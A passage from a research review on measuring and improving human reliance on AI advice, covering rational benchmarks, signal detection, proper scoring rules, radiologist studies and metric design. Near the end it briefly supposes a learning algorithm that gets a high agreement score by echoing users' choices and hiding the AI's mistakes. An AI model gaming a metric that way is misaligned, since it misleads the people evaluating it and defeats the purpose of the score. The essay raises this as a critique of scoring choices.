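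Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analyze the same data using signal detection theory and reach a compatible conclusion. They find that participants were poor at telling right advice from wrong and also relied too much on their own answers. Simply accepting more advice would have made them considerably more accurate.

### Following the wrong recommendations

The results differ for the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which deliberately used an AI about as accurate as people. Guo and colleagues reanalysed its law school admission questions and confirmed the original findings on complementary performance and explanations.

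They also agree that participants followed the AI more often than a rational decision-maker would have, but find that this lowered participants' performance only slightly. The mis-reliant benchmark was very close to the rational benchmark in every group. Nearly all the loss was discrimination loss, because people accepted the AI's answer on the wrong questions. Participants' performance was also much further below the rational benchmark than above the baseline, so they reached complementary performance but achieved only a small part of the possible gain.

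If this is right, calibrating people's overall trust in such an AI would achieve little. Guo and colleagues suggest replacing the usual explanations, which describe how the AI reached its answer, with ones that show when it tends to be right.

Berger and colleagues' analysis of the book reviews from the same experiment supports this. Participants had almost no bias towards or away from the advice. Berger and colleagues calculate that people with advice would have needed much better discrimination to match the alternative method tested, which gives disagreements to a second person.

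Across ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, people showed both weaknesses. They disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. When the AI was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time, and when it was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. These averages give a d′ of about 0.43, far below the 1.35 of the user in the running example, and a criterion of about 0.63, which means a strong leaning towards their own answers. The AI was right in 21 of every 34 disagreements and people ended up right in about 17.5, so always following the AI would have produced more correct answers on average. Explanations did not consistently change discrimination or willingness to switch. People who were less accurate alone did not lean more towards the AI, although they had the most to gain from it.

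*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compares four ways of presenting advice from an AI that uses several kinds of input. The share of trials in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice was 61.8% when they saw only the overall recommendation. It rose to 63.1% when they also saw separate advice for each kind of input, to 63.9% when they saw explanations instead of the separate advice, and to 66.9% with both. People with more information were no better at telling right advice from wrong. They scored higher because they followed the AI more often, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Always following it would have scored 75%, about eight points more than the best group.

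### When every case is unique

To calculate the rational benchmark, a researcher needs to know how often the AI and the person are right for each combination of information. These rates are easy to estimate when the information is a two-value label, because many cases share the same value. Each hotel review or legal puzzle is unique, so no one can estimate how often the AI is right on cases exactly like it.

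Guo and colleagues calculate two limits to deal with this. For the upper limit, they treat the collected data as if they covered every possible case, so the rational decision-maker in effect knows the right answer to each one. For the lower limit, they group similar cases with a clustering algorithm and tell the rational decision-maker only how often each party is right within a group. They choose the number of groups by testing on held-out data, because with too many groups the estimate would again depend on chance details of the sample.

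The difference can be large. If a researcher treated each of the 200 cases in the running example as unique, the upper limit would be 94%, the accuracy of someone who picks the right answer whenever the human or the AI has it. A rational user with 43 switches would then reach 91.5%.

| | Benchmark | Mis-reliant benchmark | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational user sees the label | 90.0% | 87.9% | 20.8% | 34.2% |
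| Each case unique (upper limit) | 94.0% | 91.5% | 17.9% | 50.0% |
| All cases in one group | 80.0% | 80.0%* | undefined | undefined |

(*With one group, the rational user gains nothing from choosing cases. The starred figure applies to someone who is free to follow the AI every time, since any quota below 100% would cost accuracy.)

In the last row, a rational user who had to switch as often as the real user would reach 75.7%. The real user, at 84.5%, would seem to do better than the rational one because the researcher left out information the real user had.

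The published results of the reanalyses use the upper limit, which is close to the hindsight standard the framework is meant to replace. This inflates discrimination loss, because it penalizes people for missing mistakes they may have had no way to notice. Guo and colleagues report the same conclusions with the lower limit, including that discrimination loss was the main problem in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. That finding is therefore fairly secure, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

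A second difficulty, specific to Bansal and colleagues' data, is that participants never gave an initial decision. The framework treats the missing answer as a random draw from the answers people give to the same question, but a participant's own answer may have differed from the drawn one. In the running example, a user who never looked at the advice would still match it in 62% of cases. Their reliance level could therefore appear to be 62% when measured against another person's answers, although it is really zero. The conclusion that participants relied on the AI too much is therefore weaker than if the experiment had recorded initial decisions.

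### Payoffs, effort and third answers

The benchmark also depends on the value the researcher assigns to right answers. Guo and colleagues give one point for each right answer in most of their analyses. Suppose that in all 76 disagreements of the running example, the AI recommends recalling a patient whom the user would send home. In the 28 low-confidence cases, sending everyone home would miss 4 cancers, and recalling everyone would cause 24 needless recalls. If a missed cancer is more than six times as harmful as a needless recall, the rational user recalls all 28 patients. That user then follows the AI in every disagreement and has an RSR of 0 instead of 0.857. A researcher who gave one point for each right answer would call this over-reliance.

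The payment participants receive in an experiment can also differ from the payoff used in the analysis. Kokje and colleagues, for example, offered a bonus for top performers, which encourages people to take risks. If a researcher left such a bonus out of the model, the framework would count those risks as losses.

The rational decision-maker also reasons without effort. Guo and colleagues point out that an explanation can't improve this decision-maker's choices, because the system derives it from the case and the recommendation, which the decision-maker already has. Real people may benefit greatly from being spared the work. For example, Fok and Weld note that finding out whether a maze has a way through is slow, but checking a path the AI has drawn is quick. They tabulate 29 tests of explanations. In five, the explanation let people check the answer, and people achieved complementary performance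 in all five. People did not achieve it in 21 others. In the remaining three, they achieved it with the explanation, but also with only the recommendation and the AI's confidence.

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) adds the effort of gathering information to the mathematics. In its model, a rational person receives advice, decides how much more information is worth gathering, and then acts. Advice can make this person's final decisions better or worse. For example, suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time at first sight and 95% after an extra test, and orders the test only if it adds more than ten percentage points. Alone, the doctor orders it and reaches 95%. With an AI that is right 88% of the time, the test would add only seven points, so the doctor skips it, follows the AI and reaches 88%. The doctor's decisions get worse even though every step was rational. Guo and colleagues' benchmark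 doesn't include this effort, so it can't distinguish a careless user from one who has reasonably decided that checking isn't worth it.

Finally, the rational decision-maker can choose only between the person's answer and the AI's. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't suit tasks that ask for a number, where people often settle somewhere in between. In tasks with several options, a person may also find the right answer after both were wrong, which the benchmark doesn't allow for. The benchmark fits open-ended work with a language model even less well. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that such systems typically don't give a single recommendation for writing, coding or planning. It suggests calling reliance appropriate when the user relied on the system and got the desired outcome, and over-reliance when they relied on it and didn't.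 This definition can cover many more tasks, but it means judging reliance by hindsight again, and the outcome of a plan may take weeks to appear.

### Information that nobody used

*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) uses the same benchmark to look for information that people or AI systems overlook. It measures how much a rational decision-maker who already knows a person's decisions would gain from also seeing a particular piece of information. In the running example, the label would add 5.5 points to the user's final decisions, assuming that those decisions reflect only an imperfect use of the label. The method can also estimate what people's decisions reveal that the recorded information doesn't, such as something a doctor noticed in the examination room.

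Designers can use this benchmark to decide what an explanation should highlight. If some feature of a case would add much to people's decisions but little to the AI's predictions, the AI already uses it and people don't, so an explanation could draw attention to it. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) extends the approach to value every available piece of information and every participant's decisions. *ComplLLM* (2026) uses complementary information as the goal for training a language model, which then points out signals in a text that the decision-maker hasn't used. All of these measure what an ideal decision-maker would gain, not whether a real person would use the extra information well.

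The benchmark can also help designers choose an AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* distinguishes the value of an AI's answers alone, which is all that ordinary accuracy tests measure, from their value when combined with the person's own knowledge. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that a less accurate AI can lead to better decisions if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly. In the running example, a rational user reaches 90% with the 80% accurate AI and its label. With an 88% accurate AI that was equally confident about everything, the rational user would reach only 88% if their own answers gave no clue to when the AI was wrong. The actual user, who reaches 84.5% with the label, would do better to follow the 88% accurate AI every time.

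Berger and colleagues propose a *hybrid confirmation tree*, which avoids the need to judge advice. A person and an AI answer independently, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen either answer decides. In simulations with the ten datasets, this was always more accurate than giving people advice, by 4.45 points on average. It needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. But in the running example, a second person who was right 70% of the time would bring accuracy to 82.6%, less than the user's 84.5%, because this user is much better at judging advice than the people in the data.

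Neither of Guo and colleagues' losses shows why a person chose badly. One user may keep their own answer against high-confidence advice because they doubt the confidence label, while another may believe the label but be reluctant to give up their answer. Their decisions and losses are the same, but only the first has anything to learn about the AI. To tell them apart, a researcher has to ask what they believe.

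## Stated beliefs and how well they predict reliance

Researchers ask people about their beliefs in several ways, and only some of the answers can be checked against facts. Trust questionnaires, on which people rate their agreement with general statements about the AI, are the hardest to check because a trust rating has no correct value. For example, nobody can say whether 5 out of 7 is too much trust in an AI that is right 80% of the time. Raees and Papangelis found a standard scale called Trust in Automation in 5 of the 22 studies they reviewed, and other ratings of perceived trust in 4.

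Researchers can also ask people to estimate how often the AI is right, or how often they are right themselves, and compare the estimates with actual accuracy. Each question gives one estimate of overall accuracy per person. For a single case, people may rate their confidence in the answer they have just given, as they did in 8 of the 22 studies, or state a probability, such as the chance that a particular patient has pneumonia.

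A stated probability also shows a person's confidence. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), a reanalysis of data from radiologists, defines confidence as the probability a person gives to the diagnosis they chose. A radiologist who puts the chance of disease at 30% and diagnoses no disease is 70% confident. In a two-option task, the stated probability also shows how likely the person thinks the AI's advice is to be right. If the AI predicts disease and the radiologist then puts the chance of disease at 63%, they think the AI has a 63% chance of being right.

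### Paying people to report what they believe

People have little reason to think hard about a probability they report if nothing depends on their answer. Experimenters can pay for accuracy, but some payment schemes encourage people to exaggerate. A *scoring rule* computes a score from the reported probability and the eventual outcome. It is *proper* if people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

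The best-known proper rule uses the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the report and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If someone believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, their expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The person's report affects only the last term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*, so they get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Without the squares, someone who believed that an event was 63% likely would get the best expected score by reporting 100%.

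The Brier score penalizes small misreports only slightly. If each case pays up to 20 cents, reduced in proportion to the Brier score, a person who believes 63% but reports 80% loses 0.17² × 20, or about 0.6 cents, on average. A proper scoring rule removes the reason to exaggerate, but it doesn't give people much reason to work out whether their belief is 63% or 80%.

People who dislike risk may also shade their reports towards 50% to make their payment less variable. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, avoided this problem by using the score only to set the chance of winning a fixed $120 bonus, so radiologists did best by reporting honestly whatever their attitude to risk. The researchers offered this bonus to a random subset of the radiologists, and it made no significant difference to the results.

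### Accurate overall, accurate case by case

A person's reports are *calibrated* if the events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they report. Calibration alone doesn't make reports useful. In a group where 42% of offenders are re-arrested, someone who reports 42% for every offender is perfectly calibrated, but their reports don't distinguish higher-risk offenders from lower-risk ones. The Brier score rewards both calibration and distinguishing between cases.

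The AI in the running example is right in 160 of 200 cases, so a user who says it is right 80% of the time has an accurate overall belief. But the AI's accuracy differs with whether the user initially agrees with it. When they agree, the AI is right in 112 of 124 cases, or 90%. When they disagree, it is right in 48 of 76, or 63%, and only this second figure matters for deciding whether to switch.

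The figure is below 80% because a disagreement is itself evidence against the AI. Someone who is right 70% of the time has reached a different answer, and that makes the AI's answer less likely to be right. If the two parties' errors are independent,

chance that the AI is right in a disagreement = 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24/0.38 = 63%.

A user therefore needs accurate beliefs about their own ability, the AI's ability, and how often both are wrong on the same case. If both were wrong in 30 cases instead of 12, and their overall accuracies stayed the same, the AI would be right in 30 of the 40 disagreements, or 75%.

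The AI is right in 63% of the 76 disagreements overall. If we divide them by the invented confidence label from the comparison with a rational decision-maker, the AI is right in 44 of 48 high-confidence disagreements (92%) and 4 of 28 low-confidence ones (14%). The table shows three sets of beliefs a user might hold about these disagreements, and what happens under each if the user always chooses the answer they consider more likely.

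| Belief that the AI is right | Average Brier score | Resulting choice | Right answers (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% every time | 0.261 | Always follow the AI | 48 |
| 63% every time | 0.233 | Always follow the AI | 48 |
| 92% with a high-confidence label, 14% with a low one | 0.093 | Follow only high-confidence advice | 68 |

Teaching the first user the right figure for disagreements would improve the user's beliefs without changing any decisions, because 80% and 63% are both above one half. The third user's beliefs are as calibrated as the second's, but they lead to 20 more right answers because they vary from case to case.

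The actual user got 57 answers right, more than the first two rows and fewer than the third. If this user rejects nine pieces of high-confidence advice, a stated belief below one half that the advice is right would suggest that they doubt the label, while a belief near 92% would suggest that they are reluctant to give up their own answer.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* traces discrimination loss, the loss from switching in the wrong cases, to misjudging either the AI's chance of being right or one's own. Guo and colleagues suggest that a designer could address the first by conveying the AI's accuracy better and the second by telling people their own average accuracy. The table suggests that averages would do little to reduce this loss, because they raise or lower a user's belief in every disagreement alike and so mainly affect how often the user switches.

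### What trust ratings predict

A trust rating is a single number per person, so at best it can predict how often that person follows advice. Consistent with this, trust in the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues was associated with more switching but not with better judgment about when to switch.

Even the correlation between trust and the switch rate can look weaker than it is, because most experiments observe each person in only a few disagreements with the AI. The hotel-review participants disagreed with it about eight times each and switched in roughly 29% of those cases. At that number, chance gives a person's observed switch rate a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. If people's underlying switch rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, a true correlation of 0.5 between trust and switching would appear as about 0.34. A weak correlation in a short experiment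 is therefore poor evidence that trust and reliance are unrelated.

When people rate their trust at the end of a study, as in the hotel-review experiment, the rating may reflect how they behaved. Someone who has just accepted most of an AI's advice has a reason to say the advice was worth accepting.

Trust can also change more than reliance does, as it did when the AI's performance got worse in the experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues. Raees and Papangelis conclude that adding subjective measures to behavioural ones doesn't necessarily make reliance easier to predict.

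People's beliefs about their own accuracy have a similar weakness. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, asked people to estimate the accuracy of their re-arrest predictions. These estimates correlated with their accuracy only in the part of the experiment where they learned the outcome of each case. Most experiments on AI advice give no such feedback, so participants' estimates of their own ability may be little better than guesses.

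### Probabilities and yes-or-no answers about re-arrest

That experiment, separate from the later one on homophily and incentives, was mainly meant to compare what people believe with what they decide. Fogliato and colleagues recruited 531 online participants, who read short descriptions of 40 real offenders. For each one, participants moved a slider to show how likely the offender was to be re-arrested within three years, then answered yes or no to whether the offender had been. They judged the first 14 offenders without AI advice and got feedback. For the next 25, they got no feedback but saw the probability estimated by a statistical model that was right about 66% of the time. About half of the participants had to give provisional answers before they saw the model's estimate.

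In 12 of the 25 cases with the model's estimate, participants could earn a bonus for a correct yes-or-no answer. In the other 13, the bonus depended on the Brier score of the probability they stated. The maximum was 20 cents per case.

Participants often predicted re-arrest while putting its probability well below 50%, which cost them money. Someone who thinks re-arrest is 40% likely has a 40% chance of earning the 20 cents by predicting it and a 60% chance by predicting the opposite, so predicting re-arrest loses them four cents on average. Participants predicted re-arrest for 59.2% of offenders, while the model predicted it for 29.5% and 42% had actually been re-arrested. The probabilities participants stated averaged 50.4%, closer to the actual rate than their yes-or-no predictions.

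Fogliato and colleagues conclude that researchers can't infer people's yes-or-no answers by applying a fixed cut-off to the probabilities they state, a method at least one earlier study used. They point out that many people, including experts, find numerical probabilities difficult, and that people may overweight small chances when making decisions. Haste may also have contributed to the mismatch, since the median time per offender was only ten seconds.

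Measured reliance also depended on the kind of answer. Participants who answered before seeing the model's estimate moved their probabilities substantially towards it but rarely changed a yes or no to match the model's prediction. They reported revising their probabilities almost twice as often as their yes-or-no answers. A researcher would therefore judge these people responsive from the weight of advice alone but stubborn from the switch rate alone.

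Some of that difference is arithmetic, since a participant who starts at 75%, sees a model estimate of 40% and moves halfway ends up at 57.5%, which still supports a yes. The display probably mattered too, because participants saw the model's probability without a yes-or-no prediction. In an earlier experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people who saw a yes-or-no prediction and changed their minds did so to match it in almost half of cases. Neither point explains why people answered yes at 40%, which is stronger evidence that beliefs and choices diverged.

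Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data against their rational benchmark. Seeing the model's estimate improved the probabilities people gave but barely changed the quality of their yes-or-no answers.

Guo and colleagues also conclude that people were better at the probability task, because they scored higher on it, but that comparison is less secure. If the score is 1 minus the Brier score, someone who reports 50% for everybody gets 0.75 points per case, while someone who tosses a coin for each yes or no gets 0.5 on average. The comparison with people's unaided answers avoids this problem because it stays within one task.

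Their reanalysis also found that people who answered before seeing the estimate came closer to the rational reliance level than people who saw it from the start, but were slightly worse at choosing when to rely on it. Fogliato and colleagues had found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups.

### Radiologists' probabilities and treatment decisions

Online participants with ten seconds per case might be careless with probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues, in a paper first released in 2023, studied 227 professional radiologists who examined chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each condition, a radiologist reported the probability that the patient had it and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Along with the X-ray, they saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither.

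Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers averaged the probabilities given by five experienced chest specialists and counted a condition as present if the average was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this study means agreement with those specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities 18.3% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing clinical history reduced the average error in their probabilities by 4%.

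Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. The AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and hurt when it gave an intermediate probability. They also helped when the radiologist had been uncertain working alone, and hurt when the radiologist had been confident that the condition was absent. These patterns held for both the radiologists' stated probabilities and their treatment decisions.

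Splitting the results by the radiologists' own confidence may exaggerate the effect. A radiologist who reports 2% for an X-ray on one day might report 8% on another without any AI, so extreme first reports tend to be followed by less extreme ones. Among confident radiologists, that change would look like harm from the AI. The split by the AI's confidence doesn't have this problem, because the AI's output for an X-ray is fixed.

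Agarwal and colleagues explain the results with a model of how radiologists combine two sources of evidence:

log odds with the AI = *b* × log evidence from the AI + *d* × log odds without the AI.

The odds of a disease are its probability divided by the probability of its absence. The evidence from the AI is how much more common its output is among patients with the disease than among those without it. A rational radiologist has *b* and *d* equal to 1 and counts only the evidence that the AI adds to what they already know.

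The radiologists departed from this in two ways. They gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own (*b* smaller than *d*), which the paper calls *automation neglect*. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 25% chance of having a disease (odds of 1 to 3). Taken alone, the AI's output is four times as common among patients with the disease as among those without it. But the output is partly based on a shadow the radiologist has already noticed, so it should multiply the odds by only 1.5, which raises the probability to 33%. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice arrives at 57%, and one who counts it twice but gives the AI half weight (*b* = 0.5) arrives at 40%.

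Agarwal and colleagues prove that if radiologists only underweighted the AI, its advice could never make their decisions worse, because their beliefs would move in the right direction but stop short of the correct value. The second error, double counting, can make decisions worse because it can push a belief past the correct value and across the threshold for recommending treatment.

The radiologists' general opinion of the AI doesn't explain these errors. Before starting, they read about its performance compared with radiologists and saw its output for fifty example patients. Afterwards, only 16% thought it was inaccurate and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice. Poor calibration doesn't explain the errors either, because the results were the same after the researchers converted each radiologist's reported probabilities into the frequency with which the disease was actually present.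 The radiologists could have had calibrated probabilities and a fair opinion of the AI and still combined their own assessments with its predictions badly.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports the same tendency in an experiment where the AI gave a recommendation in words instead of a precise probability. Participants put weight on their own first assessment even though the AI was often more accurate.

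A gap between a radiologist's probability and decision is harder to interpret than one in the re-arrest experiment. If a missed disease is three times as harmful as a needless follow-up, recommending follow-up is right whenever the probability of disease is above 25%, so a radiologist who reports 30% and recommends follow-up is consistent. The radiologists' average probability was 23%, and they recommended treatment or follow-up in 31% of cases. That would fit such caution, although averages can't prove it.

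### Correcting what people think of themselves

When a person and an AI disagree, the chance that the AI is right depends on the person's own accuracy, so people who overrate themselves can be expected to follow too little advice. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a dissertation based on a series of experiments, likewise concludes that misjudging one's own competence can cause under-reliance, and that misjudging the AI's can cause over-reliance.

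He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) studied the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill at a task to overrate their performance. Participants solved logical reasoning problems with AI advice, and some took a tutorial designed to correct their view of their own skill. People who overrated themselves tended to rely on the AI too little. The tutorial made self-assessments more accurate and helped these people rely on the AI more appropriately, but it may have made reliance worse for people who had underrated themselves. Explanations of the AI's reasoning improved neither self-assessment nor reliance.

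The running example shows how a more accurate belief can lead to worse decisions. The table assumes the user knows the AI is 80% accurate, believes their own errors are unrelated to the AI's, and can't tell which disagreements the AI is right about. The last two columns show two ways of acting on this belief: always picking the answer the user thinks is more likely, or following the AI in proportion to its chance of being right, a common habit psychologists call *probability matching*.

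| User's belief about their own accuracy (really 70%) | Implied chance that the AI is right in a disagreement | Final accuracy, picking the likelier answer | Final accuracy, matching probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 77% | 80% | 77.7% |
| 70% | 63% | 80% | 76.3% |
| 75% | 57% | 80% | 75.7% |
| 85% | 41% | 70% | 74.1% |

A user who thought they were right 85% of the time and learns that the true figure is 70% becomes more accurate in either column. A user who had thought 55% gains no accuracy from learning the true figure if they pick the likelier answer. If they match probabilities, they lose 1.4 points, because underestimating themselves had been making up for a bad way of choosing. The same arithmetic may explain the tutorial's mixed effect, although the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

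The column for the likelier answer also shows that small errors can be harmless. Overrating oneself by five points doesn't change accuracy, but overrating oneself by 15 lowers it by ten points, because the user's belief in the AI falls below one half. How much a misjudgment matters depends on how close the person and the AI are in accuracy.

A result by Caplin and colleagues, summarised in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, supports the idea that self-knowledge matters apart from ability. AI advice raised the earnings of less able participants more, but among people of equal ability, the gain depended on how well calibrated they were about that ability. The paper suggests that overconfident people rely too much on their first assessment and so underuse informative advice.

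Confidence in individual answers can vary from case to case, so it should be more useful than an estimate of one's overall ability. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), Ma and colleagues compared three ways to calibrate this confidence: asking people to think of reasons their answer might be wrong, having them treat their confidence as a bet, and showing them how well their past confidence had matched their results. Calibrating people's self-confidence improved the joint performance of people and AI and made reliance more rational in some respects, though not in all.

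### Showing people how sure the AI is

Designers can also try to correct people's case-by-case beliefs about the AI by displaying its confidence. In the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, this changed when people followed the AI but did not significantly improve their final accuracy. Raees and Papangelis classify showing the AI's uncertainty as having no effect on appropriate reliance and self-assessment as having a negative effect, but each classification rests on a single study, so neither is strong evidence.

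The radiologists saw the AI's precise probability for every condition but gained nothing on average, because they combined it badly with their own evidence. A display of confidence improves decisions only if it is right about where the AI fails, people believe it, and it leads them to change some answers. In the running example, labelling every high-confidence disagreement "65% sure" and every low-confidence one "55% sure" would separate the cases correctly. But it would not change the choices of someone who takes the labels at face value, since both figures favour the AI.

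Language models add another difficulty, because users read confidence into the wording of an answer. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. Participants overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, participants' judgments became better calibrated, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

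Getting better at telling good answers from bad matters more for reliance than lowering estimates overall. If people merely lowered their estimate for every answer, they would reject more good answers along with the bad. But better judgment doesn't guarantee better decisions because, as Bansal and colleagues pointed out, someone who correctly doubts an answer still has to find the right one.

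## Choosing beliefs or actions as the target

A designer who wants people to use an AI better can try to correct their beliefs about it or change when they follow its advice. Which user does better can depend on the goal, as two new users in the running example show.

### A true belief and a better score

Two users cannot tell which of an AI's answers are wrong. The first correctly believes that the AI is 80% accurate and follows it in 80% of disagreements, chosen at random. The second wrongly believes that it is 95% accurate and always follows it.

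| | Believes the AI is 80% accurate | Believes the AI is 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the stated belief | none | 15 points too high |
| Switch rate | 80% | 100% |
| RAIR | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| RSR | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| RAIR + RSR − 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 78% | 80% |

The second user, who holds the false belief, is two points more accurate. The first user uses probability matching, which loses part of the advantage of following the better party. The second user always follows the better party, though for a bad reason. Raees and Papangelis would call that user merely compliant, since following all of an accurate system's advice takes no judgment. But this user lacks judgment, and trying to exercise it would lower their accuracy.

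The ranking reverses if the organisation replaces the AI with one that is only 60% accurate and whose errors are still unrelated to the users'. The second user keeps following it and falls to 60%, ten points below what they would achieve alone. If the first user learns the new accuracy, they follow the AI in 60% of disagreements and score 64%. Otherwise they score 62%. A true belief therefore offers some protection against a change, but only if it stays up to date and the user acts on it sensibly. Someone who learned the new accuracy and always chose the likelier answer would ignore this AI and stay at 70%.

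### The case for targeting actions

Actions determine outcomes, since a patient gets the treatment the doctor chooses, whatever the doctor thought of the AI. A hospital can also record that choice without asking anyone a question. Schoeffer and colleagues add that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, so raising or lowering it may make no difference to the patient.

That argument is stronger against trust ratings than against case-by-case probabilities, such as a doctor's estimate that a particular recommendation has a 60% chance of being right. The dispute over beliefs and actions is more interesting when beliefs are measured with such probabilities.

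Actions also have a weakness as a target, because they depend on more than beliefs. In the cancer version of the running example, recalling the 28 low-confidence patients was worthwhile only if a missed cancer was more than six times as bad as a needless recall. Suppose two doctors both put the chance of cancer in these patients at 14%, but one considers a missed cancer ten times as bad as a needless recall and the other three times as bad. The first recalls all the patients and the second sends them all home. The first doctor's RSR on these cases is 0 and the second's is 1, although they agree on the facts.

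Effort and values also affect whether people act on advice, apart from whether they believe it. A person may accept advice because checking it would take an hour. A judge may believe a re-arrest prediction and still refuse to detain someone for what similar people have done.

Defenders of action targets can reply that the designer should fix the stakes first and then judge people by the payoff they achieve. The payment scheme sets the stakes in an experiment, but in a hospital, doctors, patients and managers may weigh the same mistake differently, so someone has to decide whose weights to use.

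The scores also shift with base rates. With a 95% accurate AI, the best RSR for the user in the running example was 0.19, so requiring staff to keep RSR above 0.7 would make them override the AI far too often. Using payoffs solves this problem too, as does recalculating the target whenever the AI or the mix of cases changes, but both mean giving up a single target for every workplace.

A third objection, which has no such technical answer, is that someone who cares only about users' actions has no reason to care how those actions come about. In the two-user example, a designer could raise the first user from 78% to 80% by falsely claiming that the AI is 95% accurate, though this would stop working if the AI got worse.

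### The case for targeting beliefs

Beliefs about when an AI fails can stay correct through changes that make a fixed habit harmful. In the running example, 48 of the 76 disagreements carry a high-confidence label, and the AI is right in 92% of those and in 14% of the others. Suppose the clinic starts seeing harder patients, so that only 20 of 76 disagreements carry the label, but the AI's accuracy with and without the label stays the same. A user who always follows the AI would drop from 48 right answers to about 26, while a user who believes what the label implies and acts on it would drop only from 68 to about 66.

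Accurate beliefs also leave the choice to the person who has to live with it. The two doctors with different views of a missed cancer can use the same 14%. This has a mathematical counterpart. Suppose a designer doesn't know how a user weighs the two kinds of mistake. Each weighting implies a cut-off *c*, and the user recalls a patient if the probability of disease is above it. Let a needless recall cost *c* and a missed disease cost 1 − *c*. If every cut-off between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a reported probability *p* leads to an average loss of

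*p*²/2 for a healthy patient and (1 − *p*)²/2 for a sick one.

Both are half the Brier score. Improving a person's Brier score therefore improves their decisions on average over all these stakes, as long as they act on the probabilities they report.

The case for targeting beliefs is weakest in its assumption that people act on their beliefs, because they often don't. In the re-arrest experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, people answered yes to events they thought improbable. Correcting a belief from 80% to 63% also changes no decision when both figures favour the AI. The theory of scoring rules doesn't answer this objection, so a designer has to observe what people do.

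The other objections are easier to answer. Individual reports are noisy, but researchers can average over many of them and correct for each person's tendency to report too high or too low, as Agarwal and colleagues did with their radiologists. Asking for reports may also change behaviour. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked people to rate their trust in an AI after every case and found that the question did not affect reliance. Asking how likely the current advice is to be right could have more influence, because it prompts people to think about the case. Researchers could test this by asking in a random subset of cases.

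### What happens when someone maximises a score

A score that describes behaviour reasonably well can still be a bad target, because people may look for the easiest way to raise it once it is their goal. The table shows the simplest behaviour that achieves the highest possible value of each score in the running example.

| Score to maximise | Simplest way to the maximum | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
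| Agreement rate | Always follow the AI | 80% |
| Switch rate | Always follow the AI | 80% |
| RAIR | Always follow the AI | 80% |
| RSR | Never switch | 70% |
| RAIR + RSR | Choose correctly in every disagreement | 94% |
| Final accuracy | Choose correctly in every disagreement | 94% |

The agreement rate and the switch rate go up when people follow the AI more, whether or not its advice is right. RAIR counts only cases in which following the AI is right, so it doesn't penalise people for following it too much. RSR doesn't penalise them for following it too little, and a programme that aims only to reduce over-reliance has the same fault, because people can eliminate over-reliance by ignoring the AI altogether.

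Only a measure that penalises both following wrong advice and rejecting right advice rewards people for telling the two apart. The sum of RAIR and RSR does this, but it works better as a test of that ability than as a goal. With the 95% accurate AI, the AI alone is right in 57 cases and the user alone in 7, so each wrong switch lowers the sum about eight times as much as each missed correction. A user with the ability assumed earlier (a d′ of 1.35) would maximise the sum by scoring 0.75 on both and would be right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 95% for always copying the AI.

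Final accuracy avoids this problem because it weights each kind of mistake by how often it occurs. But it can't show where an improvement came from, since people can also become more accurate just by accepting more of a better AI's advice.

A learning algorithm has more ways to raise a score than a user does, because it may control what the user sees. It could bring the agreement rate to 100% by recommending whatever the user had already chosen. Accuracy in the running example would then be 70%, the same as without the AI. It could also hide the AI's mistakes, which would leave no cases for calculating RSR.

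Scores for beliefs have a similar loophole. A person can be perfectly calibrated by saying "80%" about every recommendation if 80% of the recommendations are correct. Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score close this loophole.

### Support that adapts to raise accuracy

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had participants read about a fictitious person's health, goals and preferences and pick the better of two sets of exercises. For each question, an algorithm chose whether to give no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.

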